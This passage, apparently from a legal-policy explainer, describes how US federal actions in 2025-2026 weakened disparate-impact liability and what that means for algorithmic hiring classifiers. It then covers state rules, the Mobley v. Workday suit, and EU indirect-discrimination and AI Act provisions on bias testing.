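President Trump turned the federal government against the doctrine in April 2025 with an executive order, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy*. The order made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible". It directed agencies to give enforcement low priority and to review their pending cases, including those on lending and housing. It also directed the Attorney General to consider whether federal law overrides state laws that impose such liability.

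In December 2025 the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its rules under Title VI, which covers organisations that receive federal money. The Office of Legal Counsel issued its opinion on Title VII on June 9, 2026, at the request of the EEOC's chair. The office concluded that the Uniform Guidelines push employers towards racial quotas and are unconstitutional. It would keep disparate impact only as a way to detect likely intentional discrimination.

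This would change all three steps:

- Workers would have to prove that the practice itself caused the disparity, and not outside factors.
- Employers would only have to show that a practice was rational or helpful for a valid business purpose. Aptitude tests and background checks would count as job-related unless a worker proved otherwise.
- Workers would have to prove that an alternative was just as effective and no more costly.

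The second change matters most for classifiers. A program trained on past records will nearly always find some connection between its inputs and the outcome, so this standard would excuse most classifiers. Employers would no longer need the detailed studies required by the guidelines, which list 34 "essential" items of documentation for criterion-related validity alone. Burrows (2026), a former EEOC chair, defends the older approach in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, arguing that the law should judge a computer program, like any other screening device, by whether it measures what the job requires.

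Employers might also use the first change to argue that a score causes no disparity if it only reproduces the outcome gap. The Office of Legal Counsel does not make this argument, and it fits poorly with *Griggs*, where Duke Power was liable for its education requirement even though it had not created the difference in schooling.

Federal agencies have continued to move away from disparate impact. On June 30, the EEOC rescinded old guidance on voluntary affirmative action plans (Law360, *EEOC Scraps Long-Standing Affirmative Action Guidance*). The Federal Trade Commission has given up disparate-impact cases (Law360, *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*). In October, the EEOC voted to rescind its 2012 guidance on job applicants with criminal records (Colvin, 2026, *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance*). It has also sent the White House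 a proposal to withdraw decades-old hiring guidelines, apparently the Uniform Guidelines (Law360, *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*).

None of this repeals the 1991 law. Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* notes that the opinion is neither a court ruling nor legislation. Workers can still bring their own claims under Title VII and state law, as the National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) explains. Employers who stop testing their hiring software may miss a gap that a worker's lawyer later finds, but those who test it and then change it may face a claim of disparate treatment.

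Some states and cities have their own rules for hiring software. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI that has the effect of discriminating against a protected group, and from using postal codes as a proxy for such a group. New York City requires employers to publish audits that compare each group's selection rate with the highest group's rate, but it doesn't set a minimum ratio they must meet.

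Private plaintiffs also continue to sue under the doctrine. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a job applicant sued a company whose software screens candidates for many employers. A federal judge in California let disparate-impact claims proceed in 2024, and in 2025 allowed other applicants aged 40 and over to join the age claim. Age discrimination falls under a separate law, which the Office of Legal Counsel expressly left out of its opinion.

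### The European Union

The equivalent doctrine in European law is indirect discrimination. Under the EU's Racial Equality Directive of 2000, a neutral rule is unlawful if it would put people of one racial or ethnic origin at a particular disadvantage, unless it serves a legitimate aim by "appropriate and necessary" means. The directive sets no numerical threshold. Its necessity test also combines the second and third steps of the American test, since a rule is hard to call necessary if a less harmful one would achieve the same aim.

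European courts can reject group-aware scores even when they are accurate. EU law once let member states allow insurers to charge men and women different premiums if reliable statistics showed different risks. In the *Test-Achats* case of 2011, the EU's Court of Justice struck down that exception, so insurers must charge men and women the same even when the outcome gap between them is real.

Companies can't measure any of these gaps without knowing which group each person belongs to, but European privacy law restricts the use of sensitive data such as race, religion and health. The AI Act of 2024, as first adopted, made an exception for developers of "high-risk" systems, which include many used in hiring and lending. They could process sensitive data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, if they showed that other data, including artificial data, would not work. They had to keep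 the sensitive data secure and delete it once they had corrected the bias.

This exception covers testing and correcting a system, but it does not permit a company to treat people differently by race when the system makes decisions. In 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the exception to other AI systems and to the companies that use them, and the EU amended the Act in 2026.
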